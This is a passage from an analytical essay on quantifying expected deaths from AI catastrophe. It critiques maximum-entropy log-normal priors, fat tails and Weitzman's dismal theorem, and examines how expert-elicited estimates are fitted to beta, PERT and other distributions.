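This two-valued distribution has log-mean μ and log-spread σ for every q. As q approaches 0, the higher value becomes almost certain and approaches exp(μ), so the mean does too. As q approaches 1, the higher value becomes very improbable, but it grows exponentially while its probability shrinks much more slowly, so the mean increases without limit. Because the mean changes continuously with q, it takes every value above exp(μ). No distribution with log-mean μ can have a mean of exp(μ) or less unless there is no uncertainty, because the average of an exponential otherwise exceeds the exponential of the average. The mean is infinite if ln X has a Student's t distribution with three degrees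 of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of σ.

For the interval of 2 to 200 attempts, q = 0.01 gives a 99% chance of 23 attempts and a 1% chance of practically none, so the mean is 23. With q = 0.99, there is a 99% chance of 17 attempts and a 1% chance of 22 million, so the mean is about 224,000. The constraints allow many other means, and the maximum-entropy rule selects the log-normal's mean of 53.

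The rule correctly excludes these two-value distributions, which nobody believes in, but it ranks the log-normal only slightly above some shapes that are much more plausible than they are. The log-Laplace with the same log-mean and log-spread has only 0.07 less entropy, a difference equivalent to widening a uniform distribution by 7%. Yet its mean is about 990 attempts, nineteen times the log-normal's.

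Capping the number of deaths narrows the range of possible means. In the example with a median of 10 million deaths, suppose the analyst keeps the log-mean and log-spread but adds that deaths cannot exceed 8 billion. The highest possible mean then comes from a distribution with a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance of about 3 million deaths. Its mean is 1.2 billion, so expected deaths could be anywhere from just over 10 million to 1.2 billion. This range is still very wide, but the cap makes it finite without the entropy rule.

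### An unknown log-spread

The argument also takes σ as known. If the interval ratio is instead equally likely to be 100 or 10,000, the mean is the average of 2.7 and 50 times the median, or about 27 times. The intermediate ratio of 1,000 would give only 9.1 times. Uncertainty about σ raises the mean because exp(σ²/2) grows steeply.

The ratio of the mean to the median grows so steeply with σ that ordinary beliefs about σ can make the mean infinite. If σ has a half-normal distribution (the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero) with scale s, the mean is 1/√(1 − s²) times the median when s is below 1, and infinite otherwise. At s = 1, the median value of σ is only 0.67, which corresponds to an interval ratio of about 9.

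The best-known version of this result concerns a σ estimated from data. If ln X is normal and the analyst has n observations of it, the usual Bayesian calculation with an uninformative prior gives the next value of ln X a Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Writing y for ln X, the density of that distribution falls as a power of y while e^y rises exponentially, so their product eventually grows and the mean of X is infinite. This holds for any finite n, even a million, when the Student's t is practically indistinguishable from a normal distribution everywhere that anyone could check. Uncertainty about μ alone, if it is normally distributed, only adds to σ² and leaves the mean finite.

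The economist John Geweke drew attention to the problem in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001). CRRA, or constant relative risk aversion, is a standard assumption that people value an extra unit of consumption at C^(−η), where C is their current consumption and η measures their aversion to risk. With η = 2, someone who loses half of their consumption values the next unit four times as much. If ln C is normal, C^(−η) is log-normal, and its mean follows the formula above with ησ in place of σ. Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues explain in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* (2012) that expected utility exists in this case if the consumer knows the parameters, but can fail to exist if the consumer has to learn them from data.

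Ñíguez and colleagues propose to keep the mean finite by multiplying the normal density by a polynomial. The resulting curve can be skewed or have heavier tails than a normal distribution over the range where there are data, but far enough out it falls almost as fast as the normal does. The data can't show how fast the curve falls that far out, so the finite mean depends on an assumption about the tail, as it does with the log-normal.

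### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) applied Geweke's result to climate change. He treated the findings of economic and scientific studies as a finite sample from which society learns about future consumption, C. Because the spread of ln C is unknown, the distribution of ln C has a power-law tail toward very low consumption. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and so is the expected benefit of anything that would secure that unit.

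To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption and ties it to how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. With η at 2, if the value of survival is 100 times annual consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth 10,000 times as much as today. If the value of survival is 1,000 times annual consumption, the floor is about 0.1% and an extra unit is worth a million times as much. By the "dismal theorem", for any finite amount of data, the expected value of a future unit grows without limit as the value of survival does. The size of the answer thus depends on the value of survival, which Weitzman thinks nobody can estimate to better than an order of magnitude.

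Critics objected mostly to the infinity. McKitrick, in *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, traces it to a "mathematical curiosity", which is that the average of e^y is undefined for a Student's t. Nordhaus argues in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem needs special conditions, and returns to them in the 2010 paper. The value of consumption has to increase without limit as consumption approaches zero, in which case society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however improbable the impact. The tail also has to be fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk. Nordhaus finds the tail of past economic collapses too thin. Nordhaus also uses ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12 °C, and an upper limit on warming removes the infinity.

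In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) questions whether fat tails even raise the estimate. He compares an exponential distribution for warming with a fat-tailed Pareto, both of which give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5 °C. In a simple model with η = 2, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 times today's under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto. Pindyck then caps the value of an extra unit so that it stops rising above a chosen temperature. With the cap at 20 °C, the formulas give an expected value of 13 times today's for the exponential and 21 for the Pareto. With the cap at 6 °C, they give 11 and 9, so the case for action is stronger under the thin-tailed distribution. The Pareto has more probability in the extreme tail but less at moderately high temperatures, and the cap determines which of these matters more.

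Weitzman accepts that a bound makes the estimate finite but does not think it solves the problem. *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) argues that the estimate remains highly sensitive to exactly how one thins or cuts off the tail. Pindyck's example tends to support this, since moving the cap reverses the ranking of the two distributions.

The same sensitivity appears in estimates of deaths. With a median of 500 deaths per successful attack and a known log-spread of 1.4, the mean is about 1,300, with or without a cap at the world population. If the analyst instead estimates the spread from five past attacks, the logarithm of the death toll has a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and, in this example, a scale of 1.4. The mean is then about 66,000 with a cap of 80 million deaths, and about 1.6 million with a cap of 8 billion. Nearly three quarters of the latter mean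 comes from a 1 in 7,000 chance that the attack kills everyone. Five attacks with a median toll of 500 provide little evidence about the probability of extinction. The 1 in 7,000 figure comes from the tail of the Student's t distribution, and an analyst who finds it absurd has information that the calculation left out.

Running this calculation on five expert opinions instead of five attacks would be a mistake, because several experts' estimates of one unknown number are not several draws of that number. Their disagreement may be a poor guide to how far the truth could lie from all of them. Nordhaus similarly objects that Weitzman averaged the extreme percentiles of 22 climate sensitivity studies as if no study added information to the others. Weitzman answered that most climate scientists would regard the studies as rival models, not as repeated observations from a single one. Under either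 view, an expert's guess is not equivalent to an observed attack. The rival-models view seems closer to the truth for AI catastrophe, where experts share much of the same evidence and differ mainly in how they reason about it.

An AI risk analyst who counts deaths has an advantage over a climate economist, because the number of people alive is a known limit rather than an arbitrary one. This advantage disappears if extinction counts as worse than 8 billion deaths, for instance because it also prevents future generations. Pindyck allows for this by letting the value jump to a multiple of its previous level at the point of catastrophe. In the earlier example with a median of 10 million deaths, expected harm is equivalent to 239 million deaths if extinction counts only for the people who die, about 850 million if it counts ten times as much, and about 7 billion if it counts a hundred times as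 much. In the last two cases, the log-normal's 0.85% chance of extinction accounts for most of the expected harm, although the analyst specified only a median and a 90% interval that ended at 1 billion.

A large expected harm doesn't by itself show that a particular measure is worthwhile. Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem doesn't include policies, and that if nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they may be irrelevant to the choice between policies. The tail can also make a successful policy look less valuable. With an interval ratio of 10,000 and no cap, a measure that prevented all harm in the lower 95% of outcomes and none in the top 5% would reduce expected harm by only 12%.

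## Whether maximising entropy justifies a belief

The mean and spread of the logarithm of harm barely constrain expected harm. Only the maximum-entropy rule singles out the log-normal's value, so step 3 of the argument, that the analyst should follow this rule, needs a good defense.

### Assuming nothing further

Jaynes (1968) begins *Prior Probabilities* by requiring that two people with the same relevant information assign the same prior probabilities. Leonard Savage, whom Jaynes was arguing against, thought they could reasonably assign different ones. The maximum-entropy rule meets the requirement because the constraints and the reference measure determine the answer. Any other fixed rule would also meet it, so Jaynes needs a further reason to prefer entropy.

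The case for maximising entropy rests partly on the intuitive appeal of a distribution that "assumes the least" about the unknown, and partly on a counting argument. Suppose someone repeats an experiment M times, and two sets of result frequencies both satisfy the constraints. If their entropies differ by d, the set with more entropy can arise from about e^(Md) times as many sequences of results. The log-normal's entropy is 0.07 higher than that of a log-Laplace with the same log-mean and log-spread, so it can arise from about 1.4 times as many sequences over 5 repetitions and about 1,400 times as many over 100. Sakthivadivel (2025), in *The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences*, proves a related result, that maximum entropy is the optimal inference from a known average error in the limit of infinitely many samples.

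An unknown long-run rate of attacks is a single number, so there are no repetitions to count. Jaynes doesn't think the maximum-entropy rule needs repetitions, and says its main purpose is to supply priors where frequencies make no sense. But in those cases, the argument from counting repetitions no longer supports the rule. The remaining argument is that high entropy means few assumptions, which is close to what the rule was supposed to establish.

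Even for repeated events, Jaynes claims only that the maximum-entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely one if the analyst has included every constraint that actually operates. He regards failures as useful because they expose missing constraints. Around 1900, for example, physicists' maximum-entropy calculations gave the wrong heat capacities, and the missing constraint was the discrete energy levels of quantum theory. Physicists could find the mistake because they could keep measuring heat capacities, but an analyst of AI catastrophe has no such series of measurements.

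Jaynes also says that the rule is reliable only for quantities whose maximum-entropy distribution is sharply peaked. In statistical physics, the typical width is about one part in a trillion. In a small example about impurities in a crystal, the rule gives an estimate of 0.48 for a quantity between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and Jaynes concludes that no accurate estimate is possible. The log-normal for 2 to 200 attempts has a mean of 53 and a standard deviation of 132, so by Jaynes's standard the mean is not a reliable prediction.

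The rule also needs a reference measure, and Jaynes derives one from symmetry. Two observers whose clocks run at different speeds, and who know nothing about the time scale of a process, should have the same prior for its rate. Only a prior that is uniform in the logarithm of the rate meets this condition, which supports using the log scale for a factor such as attempts per year. For an unknown chance of success, a similar argument gives a measure that is uniform in log-odds, the scale on which the logit-normal has the greatest entropy. But Jaynes reserves this measure for cases where nobody is sure that both success and failure are possible. Updating it on one success and one failure gives the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The reference measure for an attack's chance of success would therefore depend on the outcomes people have already seen from such attacks.

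### Consistency

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to derive the maximum-entropy rule from axioms that any consistent method of inference should satisfy. The method should give a single answer, and that answer should not depend on the choice of coordinates. Information about separate systems should give the same result whether the analyst treats the systems separately or together, and a similar condition applies to separate groups of possibilities. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, describes their claim that maximum entropy is the only method that meets these requirements. If they are right, an analyst who uses a different rule will eventually be inconsistent.

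However, *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (Jizba and Korbel, 2019) shows that the axioms allow a family of entropies that differ in one parameter, q. The ordinary entropy has q = 1. With the log-mean and log-spread from the attempts example, maximizing the entropy with q = ½ gives a Student's t with three degrees of freedom on the log scale, so the mean number of attempts is infinite. With q = 2, the density on the log scale is an arch of finite width, so the number of attempts can't exceed about 460, and its mean is 48.

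Defenders of the ordinary entropy reply that the others create correlations without evidence. Sakthivadivel cites work showing that any other choice produces spurious correlations between independent samples. When there are several factors, the other entropies do make them dependent on one another, even if the analyst has constrained each one separately. Whether this is a fault depends on how strictly one reads the axiom about separate systems. Only the ordinary entropy satisfies the axiom if it requires independence whenever the analyst has not mentioned a connection, but the whole family does if it applies only to systems that the analyst knows to be independent. The strict reading is hard to defend for AI misuse, because the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage probably rise together.

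### A guaranteed score

Flemming Topsøe defended the rule in 1979 as a way to limit how badly a forecast can score, and Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid generalised the argument in 2004. Suppose a forecaster states a density q for an unknown quantity and receives a penalty of −ln q(x) when its value turns out to be x. This penalty, called the logarithmic score, is lower when q is higher at the true value. The forecaster doesn't know the true distribution f, but knows that it satisfies the constraints. The maximum-entropy distribution g is the forecast with the lowest worst-case expected penalty.

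When the log-mean and log-spread are known, this follows from the proof of the maximum-entropy theorem. On the log scale, the expected penalty for forecasting g is ½ ln(2πeσ²) for every true density f with that mean and spread. If the forecaster states a different density q and the true density is g, the expected penalty is higher, so q has a worse worst case than g.

In the attempts example, a log-normal forecast has an expected penalty of 1.76 whenever the true distribution has the same log-mean and log-spread as the forecast. A log-Laplace forecast with that log-mean and log-spread has an expected penalty of 1.68 if it is correct and 1.81 if the truth is log-normal. Its expected penalty is highest, at 2.10, when the logarithm has only two possible values, each one standard deviation from its mean.

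This is a sound reason to state log-normal probabilities if the logarithmic score is what matters and the constraints are correct, but it doesn't protect against errors in expected harm. The log-normal has a mean of 53 attempts. A two-valued distribution with the same log-mean and log-spread can have a mean of 23, making the log-normal's mean more than twice too high, or 224,000, making it about 4,000 times too low. If either distribution is the true one, the log-normal's expected penalty is still 1.76.

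Grünwald and Dawid's general version pairs each penalty with its own entropy. If the penalty is the squared error of an estimate of X, the matching entropy is the variance of X. For a given log-mean and log-spread, that variance has no upper limit, so no estimate has a guaranteed limit on its expected penalty. Capping X restores such a limit but doesn't favor the log-normal. In the example with a median of 10 million deaths and a cap of 8 billion, the constraints allow an expected toll from just over 10 million to 1.2 billion. An analyst minimizing the largest possible error in that expected toll would choose the middle of the range, about 600 million. The log-normal with values above the cap set to the cap gives 239 million.

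The logarithmic score is also a poor test of the far tail. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* imagines one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. The second forecaster can overestimate rare events enormously, yet the essay estimates that revealing this would take around 100 million forecasts if the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone has. The penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is infinite, so forecasters have an incentive to err on the high side for rare disasters.

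### Conflict with Bayesian updating

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that the rule conflicts with ordinary Bayesian reasoning. A die with three faces, numbered 1, 2 and 3, shows the problem. With no constraints, the rule gives each face a probability of 1/3. If the analyst later learns that the die's average is 2.5 and applies the rule again, the probabilities become 11.6%, 26.8% and 61.6%. Face 2 has a probability of 1/3 when the average is exactly 2, and less for any other average.

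A Bayesian's current probability for an event must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after learning more. An analyst who started with no information about the die and now gives face 2 a probability of 1/3 must therefore already be certain that the die's average is 2.

The same thing happens with log-normals. Suppose an analyst thinks interval ratios of 100 and 10,000 are equally probable, and plans to adopt a log-normal with whichever turns out to be right. The analyst's present distribution is then an equal mixture of two log-normals, which is not a log-normal. Applying the rule to the mixture's overall log-spread of about 2.2 gives a log-normal whose mean is about 12 times its median, compared with 27 times for the mixture, so the rule more than halves expected harm.

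The usual reply is that a constraint is not an event someone can learn about. In *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Foley and Scharfenaker (2024) distinguish direct observations, which enter a Bayesian calculation through the likelihood (their probability under each hypothesis), from information about expected values, which restricts the prior. On this view, Friedman and Shimony were wrong to assign probabilities to constraints.

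In the comments on *Putting in the Numbers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant treated a three-sided die's average of 5/2 as something to update on, and another pointed out that this assumes the die has fixed weights that one can learn about. If all possible weights are equally probable at first, updating on that average gives the faces probabilities of 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%, whereas maximum entropy gives 11.6%, 26.8% and 61.6%. The numbers are close, but they are answers to different questions. Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that the two methods agree if the initial probabilities are uniform and the constraints only rule out possibilities, but that this agreement doesn't generally extend to constraints on averages.

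The reply saves the rule from contradiction only if a factor's log-spread describes the analyst's own beliefs. If the log-spread is a fact about the world, such as how much the damage varies between attacks, an analyst can be uncertain about it and the conflict returns. Treating it as a description of beliefs weakens the log-normal argument, because the constraint is then an opinion, and Jaynes wanted priors to rest on "not... anybody's personal opinions, but rather the specific factual data".

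### Where the constraints come from

Data do not come in the form of expected values, so the usual practice is to calculate an average from a sample and treat it as the true expected value. Uffink (1996) argues in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* that Jaynes's justification for this step is unsatisfactory, and that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities.

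Treating a sample estimate as exact matters a great deal when the sample is small. Suppose five past attacks have a log-spread of 1.4. If the logarithm of the damage is normally distributed, the usual 90% interval for the true log-spread is 0.9 to 3.3, so the mean could be anywhere from 1.5 to about 250 times the median. Treating 1.4 as exact puts the mean at 2.7 times the median. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) proposes giving constraints estimated from a sample their own probability distributions, which narrow as the sample grows. This accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate, but it makes the log-spread unknown again and, with the usual uninformative prior, the mean infinite.

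Jaynes partly answers the objection that nobody knows only a log-mean and a log-spread by pointing out that redundant information does not change the result. A log-normal with the right log-mean and log-spread remains the maximum-entropy distribution if it already agrees with everything else the analyst knows about a factor. But to check this, the analyst has to compare each piece of knowledge with the log-normal, which means judging the distribution's shape directly. Often the log-normal won't fit, as when the factor is a chance of success that cannot exceed 1 or might be exactly zero.

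Someone who has only a published table listing a geometric mean and a geometric standard deviation (e^μ and e^σ) is closer to the required state of knowledge. But whoever made the table probably chose those summaries because the data looked log-normal.

Jaynes calls information "testable" if one can check whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. A log-spread is testable, and so is the statement that a quantity has at least a 90% probability of exceeding 10. But Jaynes admits that it is less clear how a statement like the second could determine a unique prior. Experts on AI risk are much more likely to offer that kind of statement than a log-spread.

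### Products of many factors

The multiplicative argument for the log-normal relies on the central limit theorem, not on entropy. A product of many independent factors is approximately log-normal if their logarithms have finite variances and no factor dominates. The argument applies most naturally to the final estimate rather than to each factor in it.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses an invented example that shows how well the approximation works. The example calculates the chance of intelligent life arising at a star by multiplying nine independent probabilities, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Each has a mean of 0.1, so the expected product is 0.1⁹, or 1 in a billion.

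The logarithm of each probability has a mean of ln 0.2 − 1, or −2.61, and a standard deviation of exactly 1. The logarithm of the product therefore has a mean of −23.5 and a standard deviation of 3. A log-normal with these parameters has a mean of e^(−23.5 + 4.5), or about 5.7 in a billion. The table compares the two distributions, in billionths.

| | Median | 75th percentile | 95th | 99th | 99.9th | Mean |
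|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual product | 0.09 | 0.55 | 4.7 | 15 | 44 | 1.0 |
| Log-normal | 0.06 | 0.48 | 8.8 | 68 | 671 | 5.7 |

The log-normal is a fair approximation near the middle, but its 99th percentile is more than four times too high and its 99.9th is 15 times too high. The product can't exceed 0.2⁹, or 512 billionths, yet half of the log-normal's mean comes from values above that limit.

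Adding more factors makes the error in the mean worse. The log-normal's mean is about 48 times too high with 20 such factors and about 16,000 times too high with 50. The central limit theorem only guarantees a good fit within a few standard deviations of the center, but the mean of a log-normal depends mostly on outcomes around σ standard deviations above the center. As σ grows from 3 with nine factors to 7 with fifty, those outcomes move outside the range where the theorem guarantees a good fit.

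The log-normal's mean can also be too low. Nine independent log-Laplace factors with the same log-means and log-spreads lead to the same fitted log-normal, but their true expected product is 32 in a billion, 5.7 times the log-normal's mean. An analyst who knows the factors' distributions can avoid both errors by multiplying the factors' means or simulating the product, but one who doesn't cannot tell whether the log-normal's mean is too high or too low.

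Sometimes even the middle of the distribution is not log-normal. Sandberg and colleagues report that their main model's result looks like a mixture of two bell curves on the log scale, because the model has only seven factors and one of them has two pronounced peaks. Estimates of AI risk often have fewer factors, and a step that either mostly works or mostly fails would have the same effect.

### Declining to choose a prior

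If no argument singles out one prior, perhaps the analyst should not choose one. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of imprecise probabilities, in which a person represents uncertainty with a set of distributions and reports the lowest and highest expected values in the set. An analyst who knows only a log-mean and a log-spread would use every distribution that has them and report the range of expected harm across those distributions.

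*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a related approach for AI. For example, you might have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your *belief* in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its *plausibility* is 4/6. If you assume that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. If you give each hidden side an even chance of having a star, it is 5/12. Unlike the probability, belief and plausibility do not depend on what you assume about the hidden sides.

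Lohn would ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, and count the remainder as ignorance. Two experts who both put the probability of catastrophe at 25% could then disagree. One might assign 25% to evidence in favor, 75% to evidence against and nothing to ignorance, while the other assigns 0.1% in favor, 0.3% against and 99.6% to ignorance. Lohn also objects to probability distributions because they enforce a structure that is "rarely justified", such as a uniform or Gaussian shape, and this objection applies equally to a log-normal.

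Combining experts' estimates brings back the arbitrary choices. Lohn takes one expert who is 15% confident in a catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. If the rest of each expert's belief represents ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If it represents confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the combined belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming. The approach represents ignorance explicitly, but an analyst can still change the answer by as much as tenfold by choosing how to interpret the rest of each expert's belief.

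Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, reaches a more skeptical conclusion about a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has four layers of protection against AI. Progress might stall, society might ban dangerous research, the AI might have harmless goals, or people might detect and disable systems with dangerous goals. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the previous layers have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25%. Maximising entropy over two possibilities with no constraints gives the 50% figure.

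The result depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Grossi splits the last layer into oversight methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't. The first kind fail if alignment has failed. This split raises the probability of doom from 6.25% to 9.4%, and a further split raises it to 10.4%. Grossi calls the first increase roughly 33%, but it is 50%. The split also isn't quite coherent, because methods that rely on aligned AI should be exactly as likely to work as alignment itself, and Grossi makes them half as likely.

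Grossi's other example doesn't have this problem. Adding a fifth layer for unknown ways to survive, also with a 50% chance of failing, lowers the probability of doom to 3.1%. If that layer turns out to contain four separate ways to survive, each equally likely to fail, the probability falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that it is probably impossible to give even a range for the probability of doom. A log-normal model has a similar weakness. If an analyst gives every factor an interval ratio of 10, replacing one factor with four raises the ratio for that part of the estimate to 100, though the analyst has learned nothing.

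Jaynes distinguishes between indifference to events and indifference to problems, and defends only the second. Observers with different clocks face equivalent problems, so they should have the same prior. There is no comparable symmetry between a model with four layers and one with eight, so Jaynes's reply doesn't settle which one to use.

The main objection to not choosing a prior is that people still have to make decisions. Suppose an official must choose between an AI measure that prevents 1% of the expected deaths in the example capped at 8 billion, and another measure that saves 1 million people for certain. Under the imprecise approach, the AI measure saves between 100,000 and 12 million lives in expectation, so neither option is clearly better. The capped log-normal gives 2.4 million, which favors the AI measure. Jaynes, following the statistician Abraham Wald, says that once the losses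 and the data are fixed, prior probabilities are the only rational basis for choosing between reasonable decisions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects existing estimates of extinction risk as a guide for governments, but accepts that governments must set priorities.

An official who cares only about the expected number of lives saved and chooses the AI measure is acting as if expected deaths are above 100 million. That choice doesn't commit the official to a particular log-mean or log-spread, or to a log-normal shape.

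## What experts can supply and which distributions fit it

Estimating expected deaths from AI catastrophe requires numbers for each factor, and those numbers mostly come from experts. Experts usually give a best guess, a low value, a high value and perhaps a level of confidence, rather than a log-mean and a log-spread. An analyst then has to fit a distribution to these answers, and two analysts who accept the same answers can reach very different estimates of expected harm.

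### The four questions

Murray and colleagues collect estimates with the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone, the group then discusses everyone's answers, each expert privately revises their own, and the analyst combines the revised answers mathematically. The experts don't have to reach a consensus. For each factor they answer four questions:

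1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes a shorter version with only the first three questions. The full version includes the fourth because people seem less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when someone else sets it.

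Four answers still don't determine a distribution. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) points out that the protocol doesn't define the best guess as a mean, a median or a mode (the single most probable value). The protocol also doesn't ask how much of the remaining probability lies above the interval and how much below. Analysts fill these gaps differently. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) told its experts that their best estimate would be treated as a median and their two plausible values as a 90% interval. Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as a mode.

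For a skewed quantity, the most probable value can be far from the median. The log-normal with a 90% interval of 2 to 200 attempts has a median of 20 but a mode of only 2.8, so it doesn't fit the judgment of an expert who literally means that 20 is the most probable number of attempts. It could fit the judgment of an expert who thinks in orders of magnitude, because the mode, like entropy, depends on the scale, and the distribution of the logarithm peaks at the value corresponding to 20 attempts.

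Converting experts' intervals from different confidence levels to a single level requires another assumption. Hemming and colleagues scale the distance from the best guess to each bound in proportion to the confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 attempts, with 60% confidence in a range of 2 to 200. Converting this to 90% multiplies each distance by 1.5, which gives −7 to 290, and the analyst cuts off the negative part. If the uncertainty is log-normal with a median of 20, the 90% interval is instead 0.2 to 1,800. A log-normal with that median has a mean of 75 attempts if its 95th percentile is 290, and about 840 if it is 1,800.

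Hemming and colleagues converted the intervals mainly so that participants could compare them on a graph, and participants could correct any that looked wrong. The conversion would be a poor way to prepare inputs for a risk model whose factors span orders of magnitude.

### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* in December 2025, together with the methodology. The paper contains nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part and made two rounds of estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies.

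The experts had to imagine an AI system that could do nothing harder than a particular task from a cybersecurity benchmark, and then estimate each factor for attackers who had that system. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had about 50 sets of questions to answer, which is a lot of work for people with other jobs.

The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. Only the disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The researchers note that this could simply be because a probability can't exceed 1. People usually propose a log-normal for quantities, the factors on which these experts agreed least.

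The study also checked whether experts gave wider intervals when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. For each expert, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between interval width and this distance. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts' intervals hardly reflected their distance from the group. The correlation is weak evidence about accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong and a confident outlier right. It also uses unscaled differences, so if the calculation pooled factors in different units, those with large numbers would have both wide intervals and large distances, making the correlation too high.

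Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether an expert can spot bad numbers. They changed 3 of the 12 probabilities in a ransomware model, rewrote the reasons given for them to match, and warned the expert that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three. For example, they had raised the chance that an attacker gets malicious code to run from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. This is mildly encouraging evidence that experts can spot false probabilities, but the test didn't include any quantities.

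For the other eight risk models, the researchers replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts also estimated a larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

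The human experts' total risk was also so skewed that its mean was above its 75th percentile. A log-normal is this skewed only if its interval ratio is above about 85. The skew arose here even though every input had an upper limit, because the model multiplies many uncertain factors and mixes the views of nine people.

In two of the models, large-company ransomware and state espionage, giving attackers current AI *reduced* the expected damage. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. They also often replaced a wide, skewed interval from the no-AI baseline with a narrower, more symmetrical one, which lowers the mean. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from overconfident intervals rather than from any change in what attackers could do.

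### Beta and PERT distributions

Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution to each probability. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) between 0 and 1, and the two parameters α and β allow it to lean either way. For quantities they use the PERT distribution, originally a model of how long a task takes. This is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with its peak at the mode m. Its parameters are

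α = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a) and β = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a),

and its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6.

They chose these distributions because they rule out impossible values, are flexible and belong to one family. They left out the log-normal and the gamma for simplicity, not because they consider them unsuitable. None of these reasons relies on entropy. The beta is a maximum-entropy distribution if the analyst knows the averages of ln p and ln(1 − p), but experts are no more likely to know those averages than a log-spread.

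The limits are a clear advantage for probabilities. They are more doubtful for quantities, because the fitting procedure chooses a and b to best match the expert's interval, without any knowledge of what is possible. For example, if the minimum is 0, the mode is 100 and the 95th percentile is 1,000, the fitted maximum is about 2,000. The expert gave a 5% chance to values above 1,000, but under the fitted distribution a value above about 2,000 is impossible.

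A PERT distribution for a positive quantity also can't have a 95th percentile more than about 44 times its 5th. The ratio approaches this limit as the minimum and the mode both approach zero, when the 5th percentile is about 1% of the maximum and the 95th about 45%. So no PERT distribution can match an expert's 90% interval of 2 to 200, which has a ratio of 100. A fit with a minimum of 0, a mode of 20 and a 95th percentile of 200 has a 5th percentile of 7.6 instead of 2.

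The beta has a milder version of this problem, since two parameters can't match every set of three numbers. In the ransomware model, the original estimate for getting code to run had a mode of 50% and a 90% interval of 20% to 90%. A beta with its mode at 50% is symmetrical, so its 5th and 95th percentiles are equally far from 50%, and no beta can match all three numbers. The log-normal for 20% to 90% matches both ends of the interval, but its median is 42% and it puts 3% of its probability above 100%.

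### Maximum entropy with percentiles

An analyst who likes the maximum-entropy rule could apply it to the percentiles directly, without going through a log-mean and log-spread. Suppose the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are known. They divide the possible values into four pieces, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The entropy of the whole distribution is

h = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢhᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each piece and hᵢ is the entropy of the distribution within it. The percentiles fix every pᵢ, so the analyst can only increase the entropy by increasing each hᵢ. Within a piece of width wᵢ, the highest possible entropy is ln wᵢ, which requires a flat density. The answer is therefore a set of flat steps, with sudden jumps at the percentiles.

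This works only if the two outer pieces have a finite width. If the factor has no upper limit, the analyst can always raise the entropy by spreading the top 5% over a longer range, so no maximum-entropy distribution exists. Zero is the lower limit on the ordinary scale, but on the log scale the analyst has to invent a lower limit as well as an upper one.

With percentiles of 2, 20 and 200 attempts, the choice of upper limit has a huge effect on the mean:

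| Upper limit on attempts | Mean, equal steps in ln x | Mean, equal steps in x |
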